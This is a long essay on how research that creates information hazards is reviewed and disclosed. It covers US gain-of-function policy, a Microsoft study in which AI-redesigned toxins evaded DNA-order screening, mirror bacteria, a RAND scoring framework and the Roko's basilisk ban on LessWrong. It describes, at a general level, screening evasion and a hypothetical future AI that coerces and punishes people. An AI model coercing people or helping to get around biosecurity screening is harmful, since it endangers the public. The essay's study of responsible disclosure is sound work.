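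A scientist who recognises a danger only after writing the paper has a much less certain route to review. Carrie Wolinetz of NIH told the National Academies' committee that if such a scientist found and emailed the right office, the manuscript could go to internal biosecurity committees, then to groups from several agencies, and possibly to the NSABB for review. She acknowledged that this process was not transparent, but thought such cases too rare to justify a formal procedure.

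### What the counts can show

Witnesses reported few cases to the committee. Philip Campbell of *Nature* said that six papers in 2015 and 2016 had seemed to need a technical assessment, and that the journal had rejected none of them because of the risk. The NSABB had reviewed six manuscripts since 2004, including the two on H5N1. These figures do not measure how many authors altered a paper or decided not to submit one because of security concerns.

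The low number of flagged papers could mean that dangerous papers were rare or that screening missed most of them. Leaving aside false alarms, six flags could come from six dangerous papers that were all recognised, or from 60 of which only one in ten was. The absence of rejections is also ambiguous. *Nature* had ruled out redaction in 2012, so its editors had to either publish a worrying paper in full or refuse it, and they may have set a high bar for refusal.

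DURC may be poorly detected. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had sat on the NSABB, believed that neither editors nor peer reviewers had the training to recognise it. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, reported that few colleagues in a highly regarded department knew much about the NSABB. These are personal impressions, but both men knew the field well and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its ignorance.

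Institutional committees may not be consistent either. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day discussion of the 2024 policy with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff. Participants supported its aims but found key terms so unclear that two institutions could apply the same rule differently. If that is right, the number of projects flagged depends partly on how committees interpret the rules.

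Federal reviewers may also have let projects through on thin evidence. In *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know reports that NIH scientists vetting a proposal in 2016 discussed whether it needed stricter scrutiny, but relied on assumptions and did not check further. The account is a critic's reading of internal emails and concerns a single proposal, but it illustrates how a project can be missing from the count of those sent for higher-level review.

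Checking a random sample of the projects that screeners passed is one way to estimate how many risky ones they miss. Suppose researchers declare 6 of 10,000 projects risky, and auditors then examine a random quarter of the rest and find 5 more. That suggests the researchers missed about 20 risky projects and caught 6 out of 26, or 23%. The policy of July 2026 allows a new review body to audit up to 25% of negative declarations each year, but doesn't require it to. Auditors can find only the dangers they recognise, but such an audit would still be more informative than any of the counts above.

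Formal review may well have lowered the risk of harm, but nobody has shown that it did, and even a good estimate of detection would not show it. Laboratory accidents can at least be counted. Between 2004 and 2010, about 10,000 investigators worked with the pathogens and toxins that the US regulates most tightly. The records show 11 laboratory infections, one lost shipment out of 3,412 and no reports of theft, although some experts think that laboratories under-report accidents. No comparable data exist on the misuse of published research. An attack that review prevented would leave no record, and scientists outside the review system differ too much from those inside it for a fair comparison.

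### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a biological agent properties that make it more dangerous, and called for new rules. In June, NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others. According to the University of Maine's notice to its researchers about these terms, NIH also required all its grant holders to review their ongoing work.

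*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that about 40 projects were suspended as a result, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of the next pandemic. Some of the suspended antibody work had no direct connection with a pathogen. The number of projects NIH flagged in a few months was several times the number of manuscripts the NSABB had reviewed in 13 years. NIH flagged so many because it had adopted a broad definition and told institutions to search for work that met it, not because biology had suddenly become more dangerous.

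The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026 prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it to spread and recreating an extinct one. They closely match the seven categories of 2012, but the new policy covers every biological agent instead of 15, and it bans funding for research that meets the definition instead of requiring a review.

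Projects that only might produce one of these outcomes are called "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research and can still get funding. The researcher and the institution's committee must first write a full assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to prevent the outcome. The virologist with the animal virus could no longer try to give it a new host if serious harm might follow, but could propose a modified experiment that was unlikely to give it one. If the work produced the forbidden result anyway, the virologist would have to stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist who failed to recognise and report such a result could lose current funding and be ineligible for new grants for up to five years.

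A single "independent third-party review body" is to examine these borderline projects, normally within 90 days. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly every year. This arrangement partly avoids the conflict of interest that NIH had in the H5N1 review. But the body's independence is limited, because the funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and the funding agency can decline its recommendations. According to the GAO, the US government's audit office, two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have gone further by creating an independent board with the power to approve funding.

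### Reactions, and a late start

NIH's director presented the policy as fulfilling a promise of strong and transparent oversight in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

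Lipsitch, who had given the 2024 policy an A minus, was less sure about this one. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes him as saying that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told reporters that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research, according to 虎嗅网.

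Lipsitch's criticism is easier to support, because the policy's scope depends heavily on what officials count as serious harm to society, and the tuberculosis suspensions suggest that some have interpreted the term broadly. Gronvall's claim about motive is harder to establish. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research. But the policy could deter permitted research whatever its drafters intended, because scientists who risk losing federal funding for five years have good reason to avoid work that might fall within a vague definition.

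The policy was supposed to be working by mid-November 2026, but apparently was not. The review body was due by 18 October and guidance to institutions by 17 November. (Another passage gives agencies 180 days for their guidance, which would be 16 January 2027.) NIH had announced in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until both were in place. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list for the school's researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist and told institutions to look out for guidance. The newest item on the list was dated 16 November, so it may have missed a notice issued at the deadline. On this evidence, the ban formally dates from July, but the procedure for letting acceptable projects resume was not yet running four months later.

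### What the 2026 policy does about publication

The policy leaves journals free to decide what to print. It suggests that they "consider" setting up reviews for manuscripts on potential dangerous gain-of-function work and scrutinise these manuscripts more strictly than ordinary peer reviewers would. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and any limits their funder placed on information. The official summary lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's aims, but also says the policy is not intended to stop researchers from publishing.

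Other parts of the text could restrict information more than this suggests. A project's risk plan can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript, as well as unspecified "information sharing management". Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The serious harm that triggers the ban "could include an information hazard", a term the policy does not define. Read literally, this would let officials refuse to fund an experiment because its result would be dangerous to know, even if the organism could never escape. It is sensible to consider that danger before an experiment, but without a definition, neither scientists nor the public can predict which results officials will think too dangerous.

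For unclassified work, these provisions are hard to reconcile with a 1985 presidential directive that bars the government from restricting the reporting of federally funded fundamental research unless it classifies the research or a statute allows the restriction. A 1982 report that inspired the directive had recognised a grey area of research for which limits short of classification made sense. Imperiale and Relman, who had voted on opposite sides over Fouchier's paper in 2012, argued in *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (2017) that much modern biology belongs in this grey area.

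They thought that classification was impractical for research that begins in open, international laboratories, and proposed controlled access instead. A group of scientists, security experts, policy specialists and members of the public would decide what to restrict. Scientific societies might hold the restricted material, since many researchers and foreign governments would not trust an American agency to do it. The group would also rule on requests for access from officials responsible for health or security, and from scientists who could use the details to reduce the danger or increase the benefits. It would have to act quickly, because most of the information would also be useful.

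This resolves several of the practical problems that made redaction unworkable in 2012. It does not settle what happens if a laboratory in Indonesia applies, or whether public-records laws could force the material's release. Imperiale and Relman left export controls and freedom-of-information rules for further study. They also expected every member of the deciding group to need an American security clearance, which would make it difficult to include foreign scientists and could revive the distrust they hoped to avoid.

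Some people object that no one can control information today. Imperiale and Relman reply that even a temporary delay is better than immediate free access, but that is true only if the delay does more good than harm. Others object that nobody has yet misused the worrying papers already in print. Imperiale and Relman call this a fallacy, like dismissing the danger of hijacked airliners in 2000 because no one had flown one into a large building. They are right that the absence of misuse so far does not prove safety, but it also leaves them without evidence that restrictions would prevent anything.

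### When the research begins as an idea

Imperiale and Relman would rather not need such a system. They would first ask whether a risky experiment should go ahead, and the NSABB likewise concluded in 2016 that limiting access to a completed study's findings is difficult. As the H5N1 case had shown, reviewers have more options before an experiment than after it. They can refuse it, ask for a milder strain or agree with the researchers on how to release the results. Each option has drawbacks. Virologists warn, for instance, that safer substitutes often fail to behave like the dangerous virus.

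Reviewing research before it starts fails when nobody foresees the result. Researchers trying to develop a vaccine altered a mousepox virus and accidentally made it unusually deadly. A committee that approved the vaccine project would have had no particular reason to worry. Imperiale and Relman therefore keep review before publication as a backup, to catch surprises and work that no funder examined in advance.

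Biosafety oversight is also poorly suited to research that needs no laboratory. In 2005 two researchers published a mathematical model of a bioterrorist attack on the American milk supply. Their work involved no experiments that a biosafety committee could have stopped. Imperiale and Relman regard the paper as an early example of an increasingly common kind of research, often done by people who know little about biosafety rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that the NSABB was discussing similar risks that year, including software that could be used to find ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

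Under the 2026 policy, purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is still eligible for federal money unless it involves a country or institution of concern. The prohibition applies only when someone proposes to make such an agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology. The milk model would probably have been allowed under these rules, and its first security review, if any, would have been at the journal.

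Review before an experiment works because the experiment takes time and money, so reviewers can act between the proposal and the result. A modelling study leaves less time, but researchers can still consult someone before they enter real figures or write usable code, so early review can prevent some data hazards. An idea hazard exists as soon as someone has the idea, and describing it in a grant application spreads it to the reviewers. In much AI safety research, any hazard would be of this kind, and a researcher who needs neither a grant nor a laboratory may face no review before publication unless an employer or colleague provides it.

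## Private consultation before publication: redesigned toxin genes and mirror life

In October 2023 two researchers at Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could redesign a well-known poison so that companies that make DNA to order failed to recognise it. Because they worked only on computers, which the rules for risky biology barely cover, they had to arrange their own review. They told people who could fix the weakness and published the full study in *Science* two years later. The scientists who warned about "mirror life" in December 2024 also conferred before going public, but the organisms they warned about do not exist, so there was no existing weakness to fix.

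### A weakness in DNA screening

A biologist who needs a gene can order it from a company, which builds the DNA from a sequence the customer sends. Many of these companies check who the customer is and compare the order with the genes of known toxins and pathogens. This screening matters because a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein or virus. But the comparison relies on resemblance to known sequences, and AI tools can now propose proteins with unfamiliar sequences that may still act like known toxins.

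Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete case for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. With Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at the company, he generated thousands of altered versions of the plant toxin ricin. They then approached the heads of two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whose screening let the altered versions through, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. (An article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), says that four companies took part.)

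Horvitz and Wittmann showed their report to a few trusted people, some in government. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and advised them not to distribute it. On Microsoft Research's podcast, Horvitz recalled that a White House biosecurity official called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, the software industry's term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The team also followed the software industry's procedure of keeping a flaw private until a repair is ready.

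| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First test and internal report | Microsoft, the suppliers, some workshop guests and officials |
| Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Repairs, then tests on many more proteins | The above, plus makers of screening software |
| About July 2024 | Disclosure to the DNA synthesis industry | Members of the industry's consortium |
| December 2024 | Preprint without the sensitive details | The public |
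| October 2025 | Fuller paper in *Science* | The public, with some data under controlled access |

Wittmann said the major screening systems had a repair within a week or two. The team kept quiet for months longer because a repair that caught altered ricin might still miss other altered toxins. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 members in 10 countries, heard about the flaw only after the team had tested the repairs more widely. In the meantime, any supplier whose software the team had not repaired would have been exposed without knowing it. The consortium's chair, James Diggans of Twist, who is also an author of the study, said members were grateful to receive the problem and the solution together.

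Secrecy could not have protected the suppliers for long, because the design tools were public. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, thought it was pointless to hide the finding from people who could repeat the experiment within a few hours. The delay was useful against less skilled people, the same group that redaction might have hindered in the bird flu case.

### How well the repair worked

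The Tech reports that when Beal ran 10,000 altered versions of a toxin through his company's software, it caught almost none. The larger test used hundreds or thousands of altered versions of each of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Performance varied among the unrepaired programs, and some flagged almost nothing. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that the average detection rate after the repairs was 97%.

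That figure covers only the altered proteins most likely to work like the originals. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives an average of 72% after the repairs, and adds that the software caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. The 72% average probably includes many designs that would not have worked as poisons. The 97% figure is more relevant to security, but it depends on computer predictions of which designs would work, because the team made none of the proteins.

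Laboratory tests later suggested that the danger was smaller than the first results implied. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned harmless proteins in the same way and then made them. They found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape and still not work. They concluded that the tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped screening. They also found that checking the designs took considerable time, skill and money, which an attacker would need too.

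In July 2026, much the same team gave the repaired programs a harder test. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that two of the four programs performed well without further changes, and that newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. The test used altered proteins that at least three of the four programs had already caught in the earlier study, so it shows little about the proteins they had missed. They also warn that better design tools could eventually make this kind of screening useless.

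Even with these limits, the study measured a defence before and after a repair, which the reviews of dual-use biology since 2012 have not done. It measures how well the software recognises suspicious orders, but it can't show how many attacks the repair prevented, and some suppliers do not screen orders at all.

### Deciding what to publish

The repair took weeks, but Wittmann said the team spent 18 months to two years deciding what to publish and how. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave conflicting advice. Some said nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought the team should publish no details because the possible consequences were too grave.

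Diggans said at a workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), that reviewers' opinions followed their own tolerance for risk and that the most cautious had outsized influence, because the authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied. This is the veto problem that Bostrom and colleagues analysed. No one could settle the disagreements by experiment, since that would have meant making the proteins to see whether they were good weapons.

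Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale said at the same workshop that his company's outside reviewers had agreed fairly easily about releasing a model. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. That focus would make agreement easier, partly because it leaves out the speculative hazards that people disagree about most.

*Science* rejected the first submission as too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech, and Horvitz recalled that the peer reviewers wanted details the authors had withheld. The authors decided what to restore by asking what harm someone could do with each item, and whether publishing it would add much to what that person could already do with public tools. The October 2025 paper contains much more than the December 2024 preprint. Tessa Alexanian, another author, said that biologists had found even the preprint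 more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology because it contained data.

### Controlled access through IBBIS

The most sensitive material went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit where Alexanian is a technical lead. The material has three tiers, each of which would save an attacker more work than the one before. The first holds the altered protein sequences, the second adds whether the screening programs caught them, and the third is the code.

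Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how applicants get access to the material. They give their identity, their affiliation and their intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides, and successful applicants sign an agreement whose terms include not passing the material on. IBBIS can release material publicly once the risk has subsided, though Microsoft gives no date. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes.

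Alexanian said the rules should let most applicants in, and that IBBIS would give its reasons to those it refused so that they could reply. Applicants need to belong to a recognisable institution or have a good explanation for why they don't. This could still disadvantage scientists at poorer or less well-known institutions. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, raised the fairness of access rules at the National Academies workshop.

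The failed redaction of 2012 had no such system. The Microsoft team also had an easier problem. The companies that most needed the details already had them, so the scheme only had to serve other researchers, and the team did not have to build it in a few weeks under pressure from a public quarrel. However, outside researchers who want to check the results now depend on IBBIS, whose technical lead is an author of the study. The best evidence that the scheme works would be independent groups using the data to confirm or correct the findings. The 2026 follow-up shares most of its authors with the original study, and its data are also available only through IBBIS.

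The industry has started to make such arrangements routine. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium that has drawn up data-sharing agreements for disclosing flaws and is setting up a permanent working group. They note that one weakness tends to affect many screening programs. A researcher who warns only one company may therefore leave its competitors exposed.

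### The botulinum toxin of 2013

The 2013 botulinum report shows what can go wrong when the people who could check a danger don't get the details. Scientists normally deposit a new gene sequence in a public database. The researchers, who thought they had found an eighth type of the toxin, asked to publish without depositing its sequence. The journal agreed because, according to Lewis and colleagues, no antitoxin existed for the apparent new type.

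Other laboratories could not compare the gene with known ones, and without samples they could not test existing antitoxins. Secrecy therefore made it hard to check the claim used to justify it. Once other laboratories had the bacteria, tests showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. This removed the journal's reason for withholding the sequence, which is now public.

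Paul Keim, who had chaired the US biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute, wrote a commentary on the later results. He accepted that scientists should look out for dangerous findings, but thought they also had a duty to let others counter the harm. He considered it unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. He had identified a problem with withholding, which gives the discoverer a monopoly on the follow-up research even when the motive is honourable.

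Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure was better on balance, because turning the sequence into a weapon would have taken considerable sophistication and the worst likely result was terror rather than a global catastrophe. Giving a few laboratories controlled access early on would probably have exposed the mistake sooner. The Microsoft team did something similar when it gave its altered sequences to the companies whose software they were meant to fool.

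### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules. Natural enzymes do not easily break these versions down, so they might make long-lasting drugs. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules.

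Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, worked towards making a mirror cell before she gave up the project. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and that nobody should make one without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

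They argue that the immune system, which recognises many invaders by the shapes of their molecules, might respond only weakly to mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. Viruses and other natural enemies of ordinary bacteria would probably be unable to attack mirror bacteria either. They also concluded that mirror bacteria could live in the environment and inside animals on nutrients that have no handedness, although earlier writers had assumed that such organisms would starve outside a laboratory for lack of mirror-image food. If all of this is right, an escaped strain could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and might be impossible to remove.

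The evidence for each step comes from ordinary bacteria, from mirror-image molecules and from people and animals with defective immune systems. This is an extreme case of a speculative hazard, because a direct test would require making the organism, which the authors wanted to prevent.

The group included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and specialists in building synthetic cells, and they wrote that they had been sceptical at first. The warning is more credible because some of them stood to lose a research programme by signing it. But people who examine a danger together for months may also persuade one another that it is real, and the group asked other scientists to scrutinise its findings.

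They had good reasons to publicise the danger. The idea was already public, since *Wired* had published an article in 2010 about whether mirror cells might kill everyone. Making one would take skilled and well-funded laboratories years, and a public warning could reach them and their funders before the work got far. If the authors had kept quiet, researchers with harmless aims would have kept working towards a mirror cell without knowing the risk.

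Redacting the mirror life warning could not have reduced the risk much, because there was no working recipe to remove. The hazard lay mostly in the idea and in the attention the warning would attract. The explanations of how a mirror bacterium might escape immune defences and which technical steps were still missing were probably the most useful parts to someone with bad intentions, but immunologists and chemists needed them to find mistakes.

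Scientists soon met to debate the warning, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at the University of Manchester that September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Much of the debate moved from whether anyone should make a mirror organism to how close researchers should be allowed to get to making one. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

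Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that a complete mirror organism is far beyond present methods and that fear of one should not stop useful work on mirror-image molecules. The scientists who issued the warning agree that the organism is distant, and they did not ask for a general ban on mirror-image molecules. They reply that restrictions are easiest to impose now, while no one's livelihood depends on making mirror bacteria. That is a persuasive reason to restrict work on the organism, but a weaker one for the ribosome, because restricting that work would also prevent a nearer benefit.

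Another objection is that the warning told people about a possible weapon they had never heard of. The best defence of the warning is that no such person could build the weapon today, or control it afterwards. This defence will weaken as the technology gets cheaper, and the publicity can't be withdrawn. But cheaper technology would also let an uninformed researcher make a mirror organism by accident or out of curiosity, so the case for warning people gets stronger over the same period. On balance, the decision to publish looks right, provided that laboratories and funders act on the warning while the work is still difficult.

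No one can measure the effect of the mirror-life warning the way the Microsoft team measured its repair. Adamala's change of course and the 2025 meetings are evidence that the warning changed some scientists' plans, but not that the danger is real or that anyone would otherwise have made a mirror bacterium.

### Scoring a disclosure decision

Diggans had asked for a shared vocabulary and a structured way to argue about information hazards. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, offered one in October 2025 in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. They designed it for RAND's own biosecurity centre and named mirror life among the new subjects it should be able to handle.

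Along with the proposal, the project's leader completes a first form, usually in less than half an hour. The form covers whether the work might produce hazardous information, who could misuse it, how bad the harm could be and what benefits would be lost by withholding it. A second, more detailed form is due within eight weeks of the start, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner. The team completes both forms again at the end, before publication, in case the work has produced anything unexpected.

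The second form yields scores from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of misuse and for its consequences. Reviewers average each set, place the two results on a grid and read off a risk group:

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous methods or data |
| High | Do the research, but share results only with selected people who need them |
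| Critical | Do not do the research |

The Microsoft study would have moved between these groups. In October 2023, reviewers would have recorded on the first form a new hazard, many possible misusers and the obvious benefit of letting suppliers repair their software. Because there was no repair yet, they might well have chosen the high-risk group, whose recommended action is roughly what the team did until July 2024. Suppose that after the repair they scored the four likelihood questions 4, 3, 3 and 2, and the four consequence questions 2, 2, 3 and 1. The averages are 3 and 2, which the framework places in the intermediate group. The team would then have published its results without the sensitive data, as it did in the preprint.

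These scores are invented, and other reviewers could defend different ones. Filling in the forms would have made the team write down its reasons early, which might have shortened the long argument over publication, but it would not have made cautious and relaxed reviewers agree. The framework does prevent a single objector from vetoing publication. Outside experts can join a review board in difficult cases, but the board only advises the organisation's leaders. This leaves the decision with people who may want to publish.

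The grid works worst for a danger like mirror life. Atanda and colleagues warn that it can give a probability of 0.01% the same score as one of 1%. If a disaster would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. They advise reviewers to calculate the expected harm directly for unlikely but very grave events. For mirror bacteria, that would require a probability, and there are no past cases from which to estimate one.

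## Roko's basilisk and the LessWrong discussion ban

The Microsoft team and the scientists who warned about mirror life consulted others before publishing. But in July 2010 a user called Roko posted a supposedly dangerous idea straight to LessWrong, a public online forum about reasoning and AI. He argued that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned the topic for five years. The idea, known as "Roko's basilisk", is now familiar to many people who have never heard of LessWrong.

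### The argument

Roko was attacking a plan of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's research organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hoped for an AI that would pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection. Such an AI could save many lives, so it would want people to build it as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival and did not give all their spare income to reducing them. It would focus on people who had thought about this possibility, since they could imagine the AI well enough for its threat to affect them. If he was right, reading the post put people in danger. The idea was later named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

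Journalists have often described the post as a way of scaring people into funding AI research. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, points out that Roko instead concluded that nobody should build an AI that would behave like this. The misreading is understandable, because Roko also offered worried donors a way out, which was to buy a lottery ticket and resolve to donate any winnings. On one interpretation of quantum physics, some version of the buyer would win.

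Roko used decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, to explain how an AI that doesn't exist yet could threaten people. He drew in particular on work on the prisoner's dilemma. In one version of this game, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, recommends it. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice. The only possible results are then $10 each or $1 each, so cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory that takes such connections between players' choices into account.

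The connection does not require the two players to be alive at the same time. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a research site linked to LessWrong, gives the example of Alice, who has read the complete program that Bob will run once he is created. The program makes Bob reward Alice if she leaves him a large sum of money and harm her if she doesn't. Alice is certain that Bob will exist, so she has a reason to pay him now. Roko put his readers in Alice's position and the future AI in Bob's.

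### Why few people accept it

Most of the LessWrong users who replied rejected the argument. Their simplest objection was that once the AI exists, punishing people uses up resources and can't change what they did. This objection is conclusive under causal decision theory but less so under theories like Yudkowsky's, because an agent that can keep a promise when doing so leaves it worse off might also carry out a threat in the same situation.

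A better objection is that no human is in Alice's position. She had read Bob's program, but nobody knows in any detail how a future superintelligence would reason. The AI would do best if people believed its threat and it then didn't punish them, so a person would have to know a great deal about it to be confident that it would carry out the threat. Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth" knew enough to become a target of this kind of blackmail, even on purpose. This objection is hard to answer because it holds whichever decision theory is correct.

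People can also adopt a policy of refusing blackmail, which leaves a blackmailer with nothing to gain by threatening them. Yudkowsky has illustrated the principle with a different game, in which two people can share $10 only if they agree how to split it. If the other player demands $6 instead of a fair $5, Yudkowsky would agree slightly less than five times in six. Agreeing 80% of the time, for example, would make the demand worth 0.8 × $6 = $4.80 on average, less than the $5 the other player would get from a fair split.

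One commenter under Bensinger's post doubted that refusal works, arguing that people can't reliably bind themselves to a policy and that the AI might commit itself to ignoring refusals, which would make refusing pointless. Nobody has formally proved which decision theories resist blackmail, according to the Alignment Forum's article. But Roko's argument also requires a reason to fear this particular AI. As Yudkowsky noted in the original discussion, someone could just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for helping to create it. In 2020 Roko himself accepted a version of this point, comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case unbelievers go to hell. A weakness of that argument is that there are many possible gods with different demands.

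### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky's reply to the post began "Listen to me very closely, you idiot". He told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only doing so could give them a motive. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article by volunteers critical of LessWrong, he deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. He wrote in his notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false.

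Roko deleted his other contributions and left. He returned briefly that December and wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas. Another user responded to the ban on discussing blackmail by threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time a moderator censored a post, in the hope of provoking regulation that would make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Yudkowsky refused to give in to this blackmail.

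Moderators kept removing comments about the basilisk for years. About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky discussed the subject in an uncensored thread he opened on Reddit. LessWrong lifted its ban in October 2015, when Bensinger announced that users could discuss the argument and directed them to a new wiki page explaining it.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

A comment under Bensinger's post divides Yudkowsky's reasons into distress to readers, the chance that someone could repair the argument, and outrage that Roko had posted it at all.

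There was some evidence that the idea distressed people. Roko's post mentioned a person at Yudkowsky's institute who had suffered terrible nightmares about it. The only figures come from a survey of LessWrong's past and present users, the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. About 79% of those who answered had never felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 9% had, and another 12% had but said they worried about everything. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about it, 93 of 1,518 respondents said a day or more, including 13 who said at least a month. Respondents chose to take part, and did so six years after the post, so the survey can't show how many people the ban protected, but it suggests that a small number of people experienced lasting distress.

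The ban probably made things worse for people who were already frightened, because the deleted comments included many refutations. RationalWiki's editors say that distressed LessWrong readers began emailing them for help because the forum refused to discuss the subject, and that they wrote a separate article in response. That article now includes advice for worried readers. Concern for readers' mental health was a good reason to put a warning on the argument, but not to delete the replies.

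Yudkowsky has put more weight on the chance that the argument could be repaired. He wrote that he never thought Roko's version was correct, but feared that "some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard. Critics reply that his original comment reads as if he was frightened. The two sides may not disagree by much, judging by two guesses about what Yudkowsky believed. One defender under Bensinger's post would have been surprised if he gave even a 5% chance to a realistic quick fix that made the argument work on humans, while a critic guessed that he gave about a 10% chance to some viable version existing.

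A variant of Roko's basilisk can disturb someone even if it is incorrect. Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* quotes a 2025 *New York Times* article about the Zizians, a cult whose leader, Ziz LaSota, came to believe that trying to save the world would lead to endless torture by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s". This is nearly the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which the AI punishes people for not helping. LaSota's case is the best evidence that someone can come to believe ideas of this kind, but it doesn't show that a stricter ban would have prevented the belief. Earlier access to refutations might have been as effective.

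Yudkowsky's third reason was that Roko had acted wrongly by promptly publishing a thought he believed could get people tortured. Yudkowsky considered this wrong whether or not the thought was really dangerous, because hearing it could not benefit anybody. In terms of the test for withholding, he took the benefit lost, B, to be zero, so even a tiny chance of harm was enough to justify deletion.

B may not have been zero. LessWrong was then the main place to discuss how an AI design might go wrong, and Roko thought he had found a serious fault in one. If he was right, designers needed to know. One commenter replied that he should have raised it privately first. Another asked whom he should have told, because there was no private list of everyone who might one day build an AI, and Roko had no particular reason to trust Yudkowsky's institute to pass the warning on. Raising it privately still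 seems the better first step, as it would have delayed Roko by only a few days. But the post had at least some possible value as a warning, and the replies certainly had value for anyone who was worried.

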